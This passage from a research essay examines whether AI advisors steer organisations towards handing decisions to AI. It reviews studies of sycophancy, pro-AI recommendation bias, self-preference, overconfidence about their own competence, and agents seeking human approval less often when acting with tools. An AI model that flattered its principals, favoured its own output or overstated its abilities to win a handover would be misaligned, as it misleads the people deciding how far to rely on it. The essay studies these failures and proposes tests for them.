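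A sycophantic advisor would agree to a request to hand decisions over whether it expressed a considered value, a factual belief or a passing mood. The chair may have decided she would rather spend her time with suppliers than on prices, and a good advisor should respect that. She may believe the system sets better prices than her managers, which the advisor should check against the accounts. Or she may be tired of a quarrel between two directors and want somebody else to end it, and she may then regret the handover within a month.

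She may also want to delegate less than her words suggest. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents in work and everyday life. In their written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. An advisor that took "I want the AI to decide" literally could give such a person more delegation than she wanted, while appearing only to follow her wishes. It should first ask whether she wants to hand over only the work or the authority to decide as well.

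Existing tests cover related questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) has users ask a model to make an important life decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and say that they will act on the answer. In early trials, models consistently handed the decision back, so the researchers added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. This is some evidence against the fear that models take any decision people offer them. But declining to make one decision in a chat is different from advising a company on whether to hand over thousands. Some users also press a model for its judgment over a long conversation, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes people who repeatedly sought an AI's permission for lifestyle choices and adopted its judgments as their own.

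*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when AI agents check with the user before they act. All ten models checked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. A model that sensibly tells the chair to keep approving large price changes might therefore seek her approval less often once it is setting the prices itself.

Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result also depends on a person reading the arguments and then choosing. That condition holds while the board is debating the handover. Once the system sets prices without human review, nobody at the company has to read the arguments against a particular price, so those arguments can't correct anyone's leaning. A board could take good advice about whether to delegate and still lose this correction for every later decision.

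No published experiment appears to hold the facts of a handover fixed, vary how much the principal wants it, and record what the principal then decides. Researchers could recruit working managers and give each ten files like the parts company's. A panel of experts with no stake in the answer would judge every file beforehand to provide a baseline. The managers would state their leaning on each file and then decide, with a bonus for decisions that matched the panel's judgment. For a third of the files they would get no advice, for another third a memo from an AI advisor that didn't know their leaning, and for the rest a memo from the same advisor after it had learned their leaning. Since the files would contain everything the managers knew about the companies, learning their leaning would give the advisor little legitimate reason to change its memo.

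The blind memo would show how information alone affects decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of memo would show what agreement adds. Each comparison would need about 3,100 decisions to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between keen and wary managers. With three conditions, that means roughly 470 managers, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The researchers could also vary the wording, so that some keen managers told the advisor "I lean towards delegating" and others "I want the AI to decide this". They should record whether each manager handed over the decision and on what terms, including whether the manager kept a veto, a trial period and the staff needed to reverse the handover.

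If agreement does the damage critics fear, keen and wary managers would end up further apart with the informed memo than with no advice. If Conlon and Schwardmann's result carries over, they would end up closer together. If even the blind memo moved both groups to delegate more than the panel recommended, sycophancy could not explain the shift, because the advisor would not have known what either group wanted to hear.

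## Whether language models favour AI in their recommendations

An advisor that recommends AI to a client who has expressed no view on it can't be doing so to agree with her. It may have a pro-AI bias, or AI may be the right answer. Researchers have looked for such a bias in several different behaviours, and their findings are easy to conflate. A model may recommend AI as a field to study or a sector to invest in. It may prefer text written by an AI system to text written by a person. It may favour its own output or that of its own model family, which is called self-preference. And it may trust an algorithm's judgment over a human expert's.

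The parts company could run into any of these without the others. If the chair asks where to put spare cash, the advisor might suggest AI start-ups. If she gives it two proposals for the sales division, it might rank a software vendor's AI-written pitch above a memo the head of operations wrote herself, or it might do so only if it had written the pitch itself. If the pricing system and the sales managers give different forecasts of next month's demand, it might accept the system's. Only a habit of accepting the system's forecasts over the managers' comes close to a view about who should make the decisions.

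### Recommending AI as a field

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 100 questions. Each question asked for the five best current investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, with an average rank of 1.23 when it appeared, so it usually came first. It was in nearly all the lists of subjects and start-up ideas, 61 per cent of the career lists and 41 per cent of the investment lists.

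The researchers call this result prominence rather than bias because they had no benchmark for how often AI ought to appear. AI may, for example, be among the five best things to study in 2026. They also counted any item that mentioned AI, so in a list of software ideas, "AI-powered bookkeeping" would count as much as AI itself. This broad count probably helps explain why 99 per cent of the start-up lists included AI.

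To test whether models overrate AI, the researchers compared models' salary estimates with the salaries recorded in American work-visa applications. They grouped full-time jobs by year, state, industry, occupation code and wage level, then drew equal numbers of AI and other jobs from each group, 2,004 in all. For example, they might compare a machine learning engineer with a software engineer. Without this matching, a model that overestimated all salaries in California would seem to favour AI because many AI jobs are there.

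The models estimated each job's salary from its title, occupation, industry and location. Their estimates were 11.0 per cent too high on average for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent too high for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models erred in this direction.

Trabelsi and colleagues then tested whether the job title alone was responsible. They gave the models the details of each job in 495 matched pairs twice, once with the AI title and once with the other title. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 per cent on average, whereas the recorded salaries for the AI jobs in those pairs were only about 2.7 per cent higher.

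The researchers acknowledge that swapping job titles doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because a full title can also suggest seniority or a rare skill. The salary benchmark may also be too low. The paper's appendix describes the recorded salary as the prevailing wage, which in the American visa system is a going rate for the occupation, area and skill level. Employers can pay more than that rate, and if they pay AI specialists well above it, some of the apparent exaggeration reflects what those specialists earn.

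A third experiment asked how many degrees and other awards a college programme had conferred in a given year. Here the researchers compared AI programmes with neighbouring computing programmes, such as computer science, at colleges of similar size and type in the same region. They also matched the programmes on the previous year's awards. Because about a third of the programmes had conferred nothing, they added one to each number before comparing them:

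error = log[(1 + predicted awards) / (1 + actual awards)]

If a model predicts 9 awards and the college conferred 7, the ratio inside the brackets is 10/8, or 1.25. The ratio was 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for matched computing programmes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 46 per cent. Among programmes that also had a record for the previous year, the difference was only 15 per cent and barely statistically significant. Much of the exaggeration therefore seems to concern programmes without a track record, which are probably new. A company deciding whether to buy an AI system that is new to its industry similarly has little track record to judge it by.

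### Preferring text that AI wrote

In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether models choose a product more often when an AI system wrote its advertisement. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping website and had GPT-4 reduce each to a list of facts. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then wrote a new advertisement from the facts. The researchers gave a model the human and AI versions together, as if they described two different products, and required it to recommend one.

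Both advertisements described the same product, so a model with no preference for either style would have chosen each about half the time. GPT-4 chose the product in the advertisement GPT-4 had written in 87 or 88 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers had asked for the advertisement. When the older GPT-3.5 had written the advertisement, GPT-4 chose the product in it in only 55 to 62 per cent of cases.

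To check whether GPT-4 simply writes better advertisements, the researchers asked human research assistants to choose between versions without knowing who had written them. The assistants picked GPT-4's version only 28 per cent of the time. For scientific abstracts, they picked it 60 per cent of the time, while all but the smallest of the models picked it 70 to 82 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore conclude that the models are biased when choosing products, but leave the question open for abstracts, since GPT-4 may write better abstracts than scientists do. The human comparison was small, and research assistants are not typical shoppers.

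The order of the options also affected the recommendations. GPT-4 chose the first product about 75 per cent of the time, and one Llama model did so 83 per cent of the time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this bias could not create a preference for AI text, but it could make one look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first option in 80 per cent of cases regardless of the text, and picks the AI text nine times in ten in the other 20 per cent. It will choose the AI text 58 per cent of the time overall (half of 80, plus 18), which looks like a mild preference even though the model strongly favours AI text when order does not decide its choice.

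These models are now several generations old. The team published a later version of the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the later version found the same pattern in film summaries. A company's AI advisor could favour proposals written with AI. AI vendors are perhaps more likely to use AI to write their proposals than a manager defending her own department, so a preference for AI prose could lead the advisor to favour delegation even if it had no preference about delegation itself.

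### Preferring its own output

The advertisements also allow a rough test of self-preference. If GPT-4 favoured its own writing in particular, it should have chosen GPT-4's advertisements more often than other models did, but it did not. Mixtral, a model from a different company, chose them 95 or 96 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose them about 90 per cent of the time. Most of the preference that Laurito and colleagues measured therefore seems to be common to many models.

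Self-preference has mostly worried researchers who use models to grade other models' answers, because a grader that favours its own style can rank the wrong model first. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines the problem in recruitment, where applicants use AI to polish their CVs and employers may use it to help assess them. If an employer's model favours its own prose, applicants who use the same model gain an advantage unrelated to their suitability for the job.

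A model can also favour itself when recommending products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name or recommend brands in 42 categories. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. The models did not favour their developers' other products in the same way. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

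For the parts company, this matters most after the board has decided to use AI. An advisor from Anthropic might steer the board towards a sales system built on Claude, but Parikh's result doesn't suggest that the advisor would be more likely to recommend replacing the managers.

### Trusting an algorithm over an expert

Studies have often found that people trust an algorithm less than a human expert even when the algorithm performs better, a tendency called algorithm aversion. One might expect a language model trained on human writing to share it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, ran two kinds of test for this, which gave opposite results in mid-2024.

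In the first test, eight models rated their trust in an expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to hiring and firing employees. All eight rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. In the second test, the models saw ten past predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, then had to bet 100 dollars on one of the two for the next case. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the researchers varied which one was more accurate. This time the models tended to favour the algorithm, and often bet on it even when the expert had the better record.

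In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table converts their statistical estimates into the chance that a model bets on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models tested | When the human expert was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
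| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models mostly followed the evidence. They still did slightly better when the algorithm was the right choice, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Their stated trust, meanwhile, had shifted towards algorithms. The average gap between their ratings of the expert and the algorithm had almost disappeared, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. In both years, therefore, a model's stated trust in algorithms was a poor guide to its bets, although the mismatch had changed direction.

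This makes it risky to infer much from a single question. If the parts company's chair asks whether she should trust pricing algorithms, the answer may reflect an attitude that would hardly matter if she gave the advisor the records of both the system and the managers. In 2024 the label also affected trust: models gave less trust to an "LLM agent" (an AI system built on a language model) than to a plain "algorithm", so a study of trust in algorithms may overstate how far a model would trust another AI system.

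Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that models can defer to people more than to AI. They gave four models yes-or-no questions about short texts, general knowledge and ethics, and told them how people or other models had answered. The reported answers were right half the time, so overall they were no better than guesses. When told that nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a question about a text, the models gave that answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when told that nine other models agreed on it. On ethical questions the figures were 64 and 39 per cent.

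A second experiment showed the four models conflicting answers, one attributed to a human and the other to a language model. The models seldom changed their original answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question. When the human was described only as a friend of the user, they moved towards the human in 28 to 40 per cent of cases and towards the other model in the rest. The human expert's advantage therefore came from the word "expert" rather than from being human. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test an AI system with an equally impressive label.

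The parts company's file could create the same effect by accident. If it describes the managers as "specialists with twenty years in farm machinery" and the system as "the software", the advisor may give the managers' objections too much weight. A vendor's brochure is likely to have the opposite effect.

### Where a preference for AI might come from

The simplest explanation is that models learn to favour AI from their training text, which contains many articles about AI's growth and promise. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models prefer certain brands and institutions, and similarly suggests that they favour names that appear often and in positive contexts. Parikh has some evidence that models learn to associate particular answers with advice during pretraining. He gave an open model that had only been pretrained the start of a sentence recommending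 a good web browser, and it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence was about a well-known browser instead, it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20.

However, models may mention AI often without favouring it. In an earlier version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues compared how 12 open models internally represent the names of academic fields and phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". Of all the fields, "artificial intelligence" was closest to these phrases, but it was also closest to phrases about the most disappointing discipline. This suggests that models readily associate AI with the subject of academic fields, whether or not the context is favourable. That could explain why AI appears in so many lists of recommendations, but it is a weaker explanation for the inflated salaries.

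A model might also favour AI because its developer has trained it to describe itself as an AI assistant. Trabelsi and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiments give it little support. Their instructions for the recommendation lists covered only the format of the answer and didn't tell the model that it was an AI, though it may have learned this in training. A direct test would give the same model different identities, such as a human careers adviser and an AI assistant, and compare its answers. Parikh's finding about Claude shows that a model's identity can affect which assistant it recommends, but this is much narrower than favouring AI as a whole.

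Parikh provides better evidence that preference training can change recommendations, although his study tested recommendations of brands. To see when the models' choices changed, he used three open model families whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. He gave each copy a list containing the brand that models usually name first in a category and the one they usually end up recommending. Training on sample conversations made little difference, but preference training then raised the probability of picking the usually recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points.

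The training data hardly mentioned the brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers for requests for advice in the categories where the two brands differed, and found only three in which the better-rated answer named the recommended brand first. The models must have learned something more general about what a good recommendation looks like. In one model family, GPT-4o had rated the answers, and training moved the model's recommendations towards GPT-4o's own by about 8 points. If AI judges favour AI, models trained on their ratings might come to favour it too, even if the training data never compared an AI option with anything else.

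It is unclear whether this has happened. Preference training shifted the models' recommendations from the most obvious brands towards ones with a specialist following, such as from Nike to Brooks. If AI is the obvious answer to a question about what to study, the same training might make models recommend it less. Parikh did not test AI as a field, and all three model families came from one laboratory.

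The wording of a question can lead models to recommend AI more often even if they have no preference for it. In all 100 of their questions, Trabelsi and colleagues asked for the top, best or most promising options at present. They cite an anonymous study under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which they say found that such superlatives and references to the present make models recommend AI more often. This is plausible, because a question about "the most promising field right now" invites answers drawn from the news. Someone who asked which trade would still suit her in thirty years might get a different list. Parikh likewise found that wording affected which brands models chose. When he asked them to name one brand, they gave the one they would normally name first in 89 per cent of their answers, but they did so in only 31 per cent when he asked for recommendations and then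 for a pick.

However, wording of this kind can't explain the salary results, because those questions asked only for a number and differed only in the title. Commercial motives don't easily explain them either, because whatever causes the exaggeration now seems to affect both open models and closed ones, which companies sell without releasing their weights. With the newer models and revised tests, closed models overestimated AI salaries by an average of about 7 points more than matched salaries, and open models by about 8. In the earlier version of the paper, the gap was 10 points for closed models and 4 for open ones, which might have suggested that developers were promoting their own industry.

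### How far this is from advice on handing over authority

None of these studies asked a model whether an organisation should hand decisions to AI. Most asked what to study, buy or invest in. Someone who takes that advice still makes her own decisions afterwards, and can usually change course or sell the shares. The parts company would find it much harder to take back its sales division after handing it to AI.

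Overestimating what AI specialists earn may make an advisor more cautious about delegation. Suppose the parts company would have to hire three AI engineers to run the new sales system. If the advisor overestimates their salaries, the system will look more expensive than it is and the board may decide to keep its managers, though the same mistake could draw a student into an AI career. To favour delegation, an advisor would have to overrate what AI systems achieve, not just what AI specialists earn. This may include overrating its own chance of success, which needs to be tested separately.

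An error in the AI system's favour changes the recommendation only if it is larger than the gap between the options. Suppose an AI system would save the company £1 million a year and an outside firm staffed by people would save £1.05 million. An advisor that overestimated only the AI system's savings by 7.5 per cent would put them at £1.075 million and recommend the wrong option. If the outside firm would save £1.2 million, the same error would not change the recommendation. The 7.5 per cent comes from the salary experiment and is used here as an illustration, not as an estimate of how much models exaggerate savings.

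The bets that Bo and colleagues offered are closer to delegation, because the model had to choose who would make the next prediction. They were also much easier than a board's decision. One predictor was right nine times in ten and the other no better than a coin toss, and only one further prediction was at stake. The parts company's board might have six months of figures in which the rival's system did slightly better than human managers in some product lines and slightly worse in others. Newer models did well on the bets, which is reassuring evidence that they can read a clear record. When the record is short or mixed, an advisor has to rely more on its general expectations of people and machines, and the newer models' stated ratings suggest that these expectations have shifted in favour of machines.

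## AI advisors judging their own competence

When the parts company's chair asks her advisor whether she should let it run the sales division, the advisor has to judge its own competence. If it overrates its chance of success, it may recommend a harmful handover even if it has no general preference for AI and doesn't know what the chair wants to hear.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that an advisor's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it claims an 80 per cent chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks it will complete from the tasks it will fail.

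An advisor's estimates of its own success can be well calibrated without distinguishing the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose it would complete 60 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a 60 per cent chance, it is well calibrated but can't help the board choose which tasks to hand over. If it gives 99 per cent to the 60 tasks it will complete and 95 per cent to the other 40, it separates the two groups perfectly, but a board that trusted these figures would hand over all 100.

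Researchers usually measure overconfidence as the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. They measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An advisor that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks successes above failures scores 1.

What the advisor is predicting also matters. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can give different answers to the same question, so its confidence in one finished answer differs from its chance of solving the problem. A board considering a handover needs to know the chance of solving the problem. For work with many steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the estimate should be the chance that the whole task eventually succeeds, because several actions may be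 correct at any one step.

### When delegation pays

Suppose that success at a task is worth 10 to the parts company, failure costs 30, and keeping the task with the managers is worth 4. If p is the AI system's chance of success, then

value of delegating = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

Delegating the task is worth more than the 4 the board gets by keeping it only if the system's chance of success is above 85 per cent. If the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time, delegation is worth 2. But if it reports 90 per cent, delegation looks worth 6, so the board hands over the task and ends up 2 worse off than if it had kept it. Underconfidence can do as much harm. If the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time but reports 80, the board keeps the task and gets 4 instead of 6.

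An error does harm only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for delegating. A system that succeeds half the time but reports 80 per cent is badly overconfident, yet the board still keeps the task because 80 per cent is below the threshold. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a failure meant a loss of 5 instead of 30, delegation would be worthwhile above 60 per cent, and a system that reported 90 per cent instead of 80 would do no harm, since both figures are above the threshold.

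The threshold also depends on the value of keeping the task with the managers. If they left after an earlier, mistaken handover, keeping the task may be worth nothing. Delegation is then worthwhile if the system succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time, so the system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time becomes the right choice.

Delegation can be worthwhile even when an AI system's average success rate is too low, provided the system can distinguish the tasks it is more likely to do well. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of success at half of 100 tasks and a 65 per cent chance at the rest, for an average of 80 per cent. Handing over all 100 is worth 200, while keeping them all is worth 400. If the system can identify the tasks with the 95 per cent chance, the board can hand over only those and keep the rest, which is worth 600.

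*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that can pass a task to a stronger model partway through. The agent should do so when carrying on has a higher expected loss than handing over. Shaikh derives a limit on the loss from wrong choices that depends on how well calibrated the agent is, and identifies confident but wrong predictions as the main danger.

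### What models predict about their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks, which on average required changes to 107 lines of code across four files. Before each task, a copy of the model read the task description and the existing code, without running or changing anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Other copies gave their estimates after seeing the finished work. Some of these only reviewed it, while others were told to look for bugs first.

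| Model | Actual success | Predicted beforehand | Predicted after a review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With the payoffs above, the expected value of delegating to Gemini 3 Pro would be nearly 10 based on its own forecast, but about −21 based on its actual success rate. The models were also poor at telling apart the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Their scores on this were between 0.53 and 0.64 before starting, and seemed to get slightly worse after they reviewed the finished work, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

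Asking several models beforehand would not have helped much. In 87 per cent of cases, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether overconfidence leads models to take on work they should refuse. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and then learned the result if it had accepted.

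Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, so its profits rose. It had some ability to tell good contracts from bad ones from the start. That ability did not improve, but it became more useful once the model stopped accepting nearly everything.

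Large errors also appear in other kinds of work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2, the strongest model for which it gives figures, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported 77 per cent confidence on average, but only 31 per cent of the tasks succeeded.

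*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on unsolved mathematical conjectures. The model's estimates of its chance of success were poorly calibrated, but fairly good at separating the problems it solved from those it did not. Its average estimate was 62 per cent, but it solved only 9 of 87 problems, or 10 per cent. Its discrimination score of 0.71 was better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to decide whether any one attempt was worth making.

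Researchers often run these tests on difficult tasks, which probably makes models look more overconfident than they would be on routine work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An advisor might therefore underrate its ability to reprice spark plugs and overrate its ability to renegotiate with a wholesaler.

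Claude Opus 4.5 also became underconfident during Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks. Its average estimate of its chance of success was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through a task and 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was 10 points below its success rate. The estimate fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a manager who stopped the work when it dropped would have abandoned many attempts that would have succeeded.

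### Whether newer models predict better

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models judge their own competence better. On single-step programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling which tasks they would solve, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On longer tasks, models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at judging their own competence than models that did not. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that larger models' ratings of their confidence and ability were closer to their actual performance on standard tasks. Models' ratings of how much effort a task would take predicted success better, though they were sometimes slightly pessimistic.

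*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested more recent models, but asked for their confidence only after they had answered a question. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap may come from the marking, since a provisional re-marking counted fewer answers as wrong. If the figures carried over to the parts company's decision, a handover worth about 3 would look worth about 9, and the board would wrongly delegate.

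A model's calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. If it always estimates its chance of success at 90 per cent, its overconfidence will shrink as its actual success rate rises towards that figure. But the improvement may disappear once people give the more capable model harder work.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models know more about AI systems in general than about themselves. It compared models' descriptions and predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in tests of capability, sycophancy and other traits. Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than small models did, and their predictions about themselves fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. A chair who asks an AI advisor "can you do this?" may therefore get an answer about a typical AI system rather than about the advisor itself. If the advisor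 bases its idea of a typical system on text about older ones, it could even understate its abilities.

### How stated confidence affects reliance

A wrong estimate does harm only if somebody acts on it. According to *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026), users often can't judge how competent an agent is at a given task, and agents rarely show well-calibrated uncertainty. The parts company's board may then have little evidence of the advisor's competence beyond its own claim. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* warns that users who receive poorly calibrated estimates might trust faulty answers or doubt accurate ones. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how models behave. Maier and colleagues' charity experiment also suggests that people do not always act on advice that impresses them.

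A board could protect itself by discounting the advisor's claims. If the advisor has claimed 90 per cent success in the past and achieved 80, the directors can subtract 10 points. This requires a record of similar tasks, which a board considering its first handover doesn't have. Always subtracting 10 points would also penalise a well-calibrated advisor, because the board would turn down a handover worth 6 points.

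Researchers could measure how stated confidence affects delegation by giving managers the payoffs above and identical files, and varying only whether the advisor reported 80 or 90 per cent. The difference in how many managers delegated would show how much they relied on the number. A third version, in which the advisor wrote "I'm confident I can do this" and gave no number, would show whether words have a similar effect.

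### Why the reliability level matters

A claim that an AI system "can do a day's work" leaves out how often it succeeds. The best-known measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability. METR reports horizons at 50 and 80 per cent reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80 per cent were about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent.

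*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. The table applies the fivefold ratio to that figure and extends it to other reliability levels. It assumes, as METR's method does, that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles.

| Required chance of success | Longest suitable task |
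|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 85% (the parts company's threshold) | 1.6 hours |
| 98% | 8 minutes |

The figures are only illustrative, because the ratio comes from older models and the last row relies on extending the curve a long way. They still show why a chair who reads "12 hours" shouldn't hand over jobs of that length. With an even chance of success, each job would be worth −10 to the company. METR (2026) gives the same warning, and adds that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 per cent, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect.

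The measurements have become less precise. Lee notes that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. In March 2026, METR (2026) lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent after correcting a modelling mistake. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could establish only that the newer Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The tasks are also well-defined software problems with checkable answers, unlike much of a sales division's work.

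A fixed reliability level can also make AI look worse than it is, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest tasks at which a model is more reliable than METR's human experts. It finds that this horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 per cent horizon over the same period. The delegation rule already accounts for human failure in the value of keeping the task. If the managers face the same payoffs, keeping the task is worth 4 only if they succeed 85 per cent of the time. If they succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth −6, and a system with a 65 per cent success rate would be the better choice, although dropping the task might be best.

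### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above. It found none at AL5.

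Anthropic drew the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models had rated how much of the work AI had done. The ratings might overstate Claude's contribution if the models favour their own model family or if Claude's agents leave fuller records than people do. They might understate it if staff don't mention routine help from Claude.

Using human raters would not necessarily solve this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk. The survey's problems included its small sample and wording, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar questions.

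ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside study by METR, published in November, concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This makes it more believable that Claude does a large part of the work, but a faster pace doesn't confirm that it leads 26 per cent of it. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

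Anthropic could test the ratings by giving a random sample of the records to several raters, including human specialists and other companies' models. Some raters would see Claude's name replaced with the name of a rival model or a human contractor. If Anthropic's models reported more AI leadership only when they saw Claude's name, that would point to self-preference. The same version of one model should rate both the February and August records, since a more generous rater in August could by itself make the ratings rise.

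The index measures who did the work, but the delegation rule depends on how often the work succeeded and how serious the failures were. A research manager therefore could not decide whether to delegate more from the index alone, even if it were perfectly accurate.

### Honest and interested error

An advisor makes an honest error when it tries to give the right estimate and gets it wrong. An interested error benefits the advisor or its supplier, for example by winning the supplier a contract. Either kind of error could lead an advisor with an 80 per cent success rate to report 90 per cent.

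Barkan and colleagues provide some evidence that the errors are honest. The models they tested made roughly rational decisions given their stated chances of success. A model acting on lower estimates than it stated should have declined more of the contracts that would lose money. The evidence is limited because the money was fictional. Each model also stated its estimate alongside its decision, so it may have just matched the decision to the estimate.

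Another test is whether a model is equally optimistic about other models' work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own and each other's finished work from 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's work higher. GPT gave its own work a 74 per cent chance of being correct and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave GPT's work 91 per cent and its own 72 per cent. GPT had succeeded more often across the full set of tasks, so part of both gaps probably reflected better work. Both models overrated both sets of work, which fits a general optimism about AI-written code better than it fits self-preference.

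The most direct test would adapt the earlier test that changes who profits. One version of the parts company's file could state that the board will buy the supplier's sales system if the estimate is above 85 per cent. Another could state that the board has already ruled out that supplier and wants the figure only for its records. If the estimate were higher when a sale depended on it, at least part of the error would come from a bias towards making the sale.

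A model's failure to learn from its results is weaker evidence. An honest advisor should become less confident as its failures accumulate, but several models that Barkan and colleagues tested barely did, even though their overconfidence was costing them money in the experiment.

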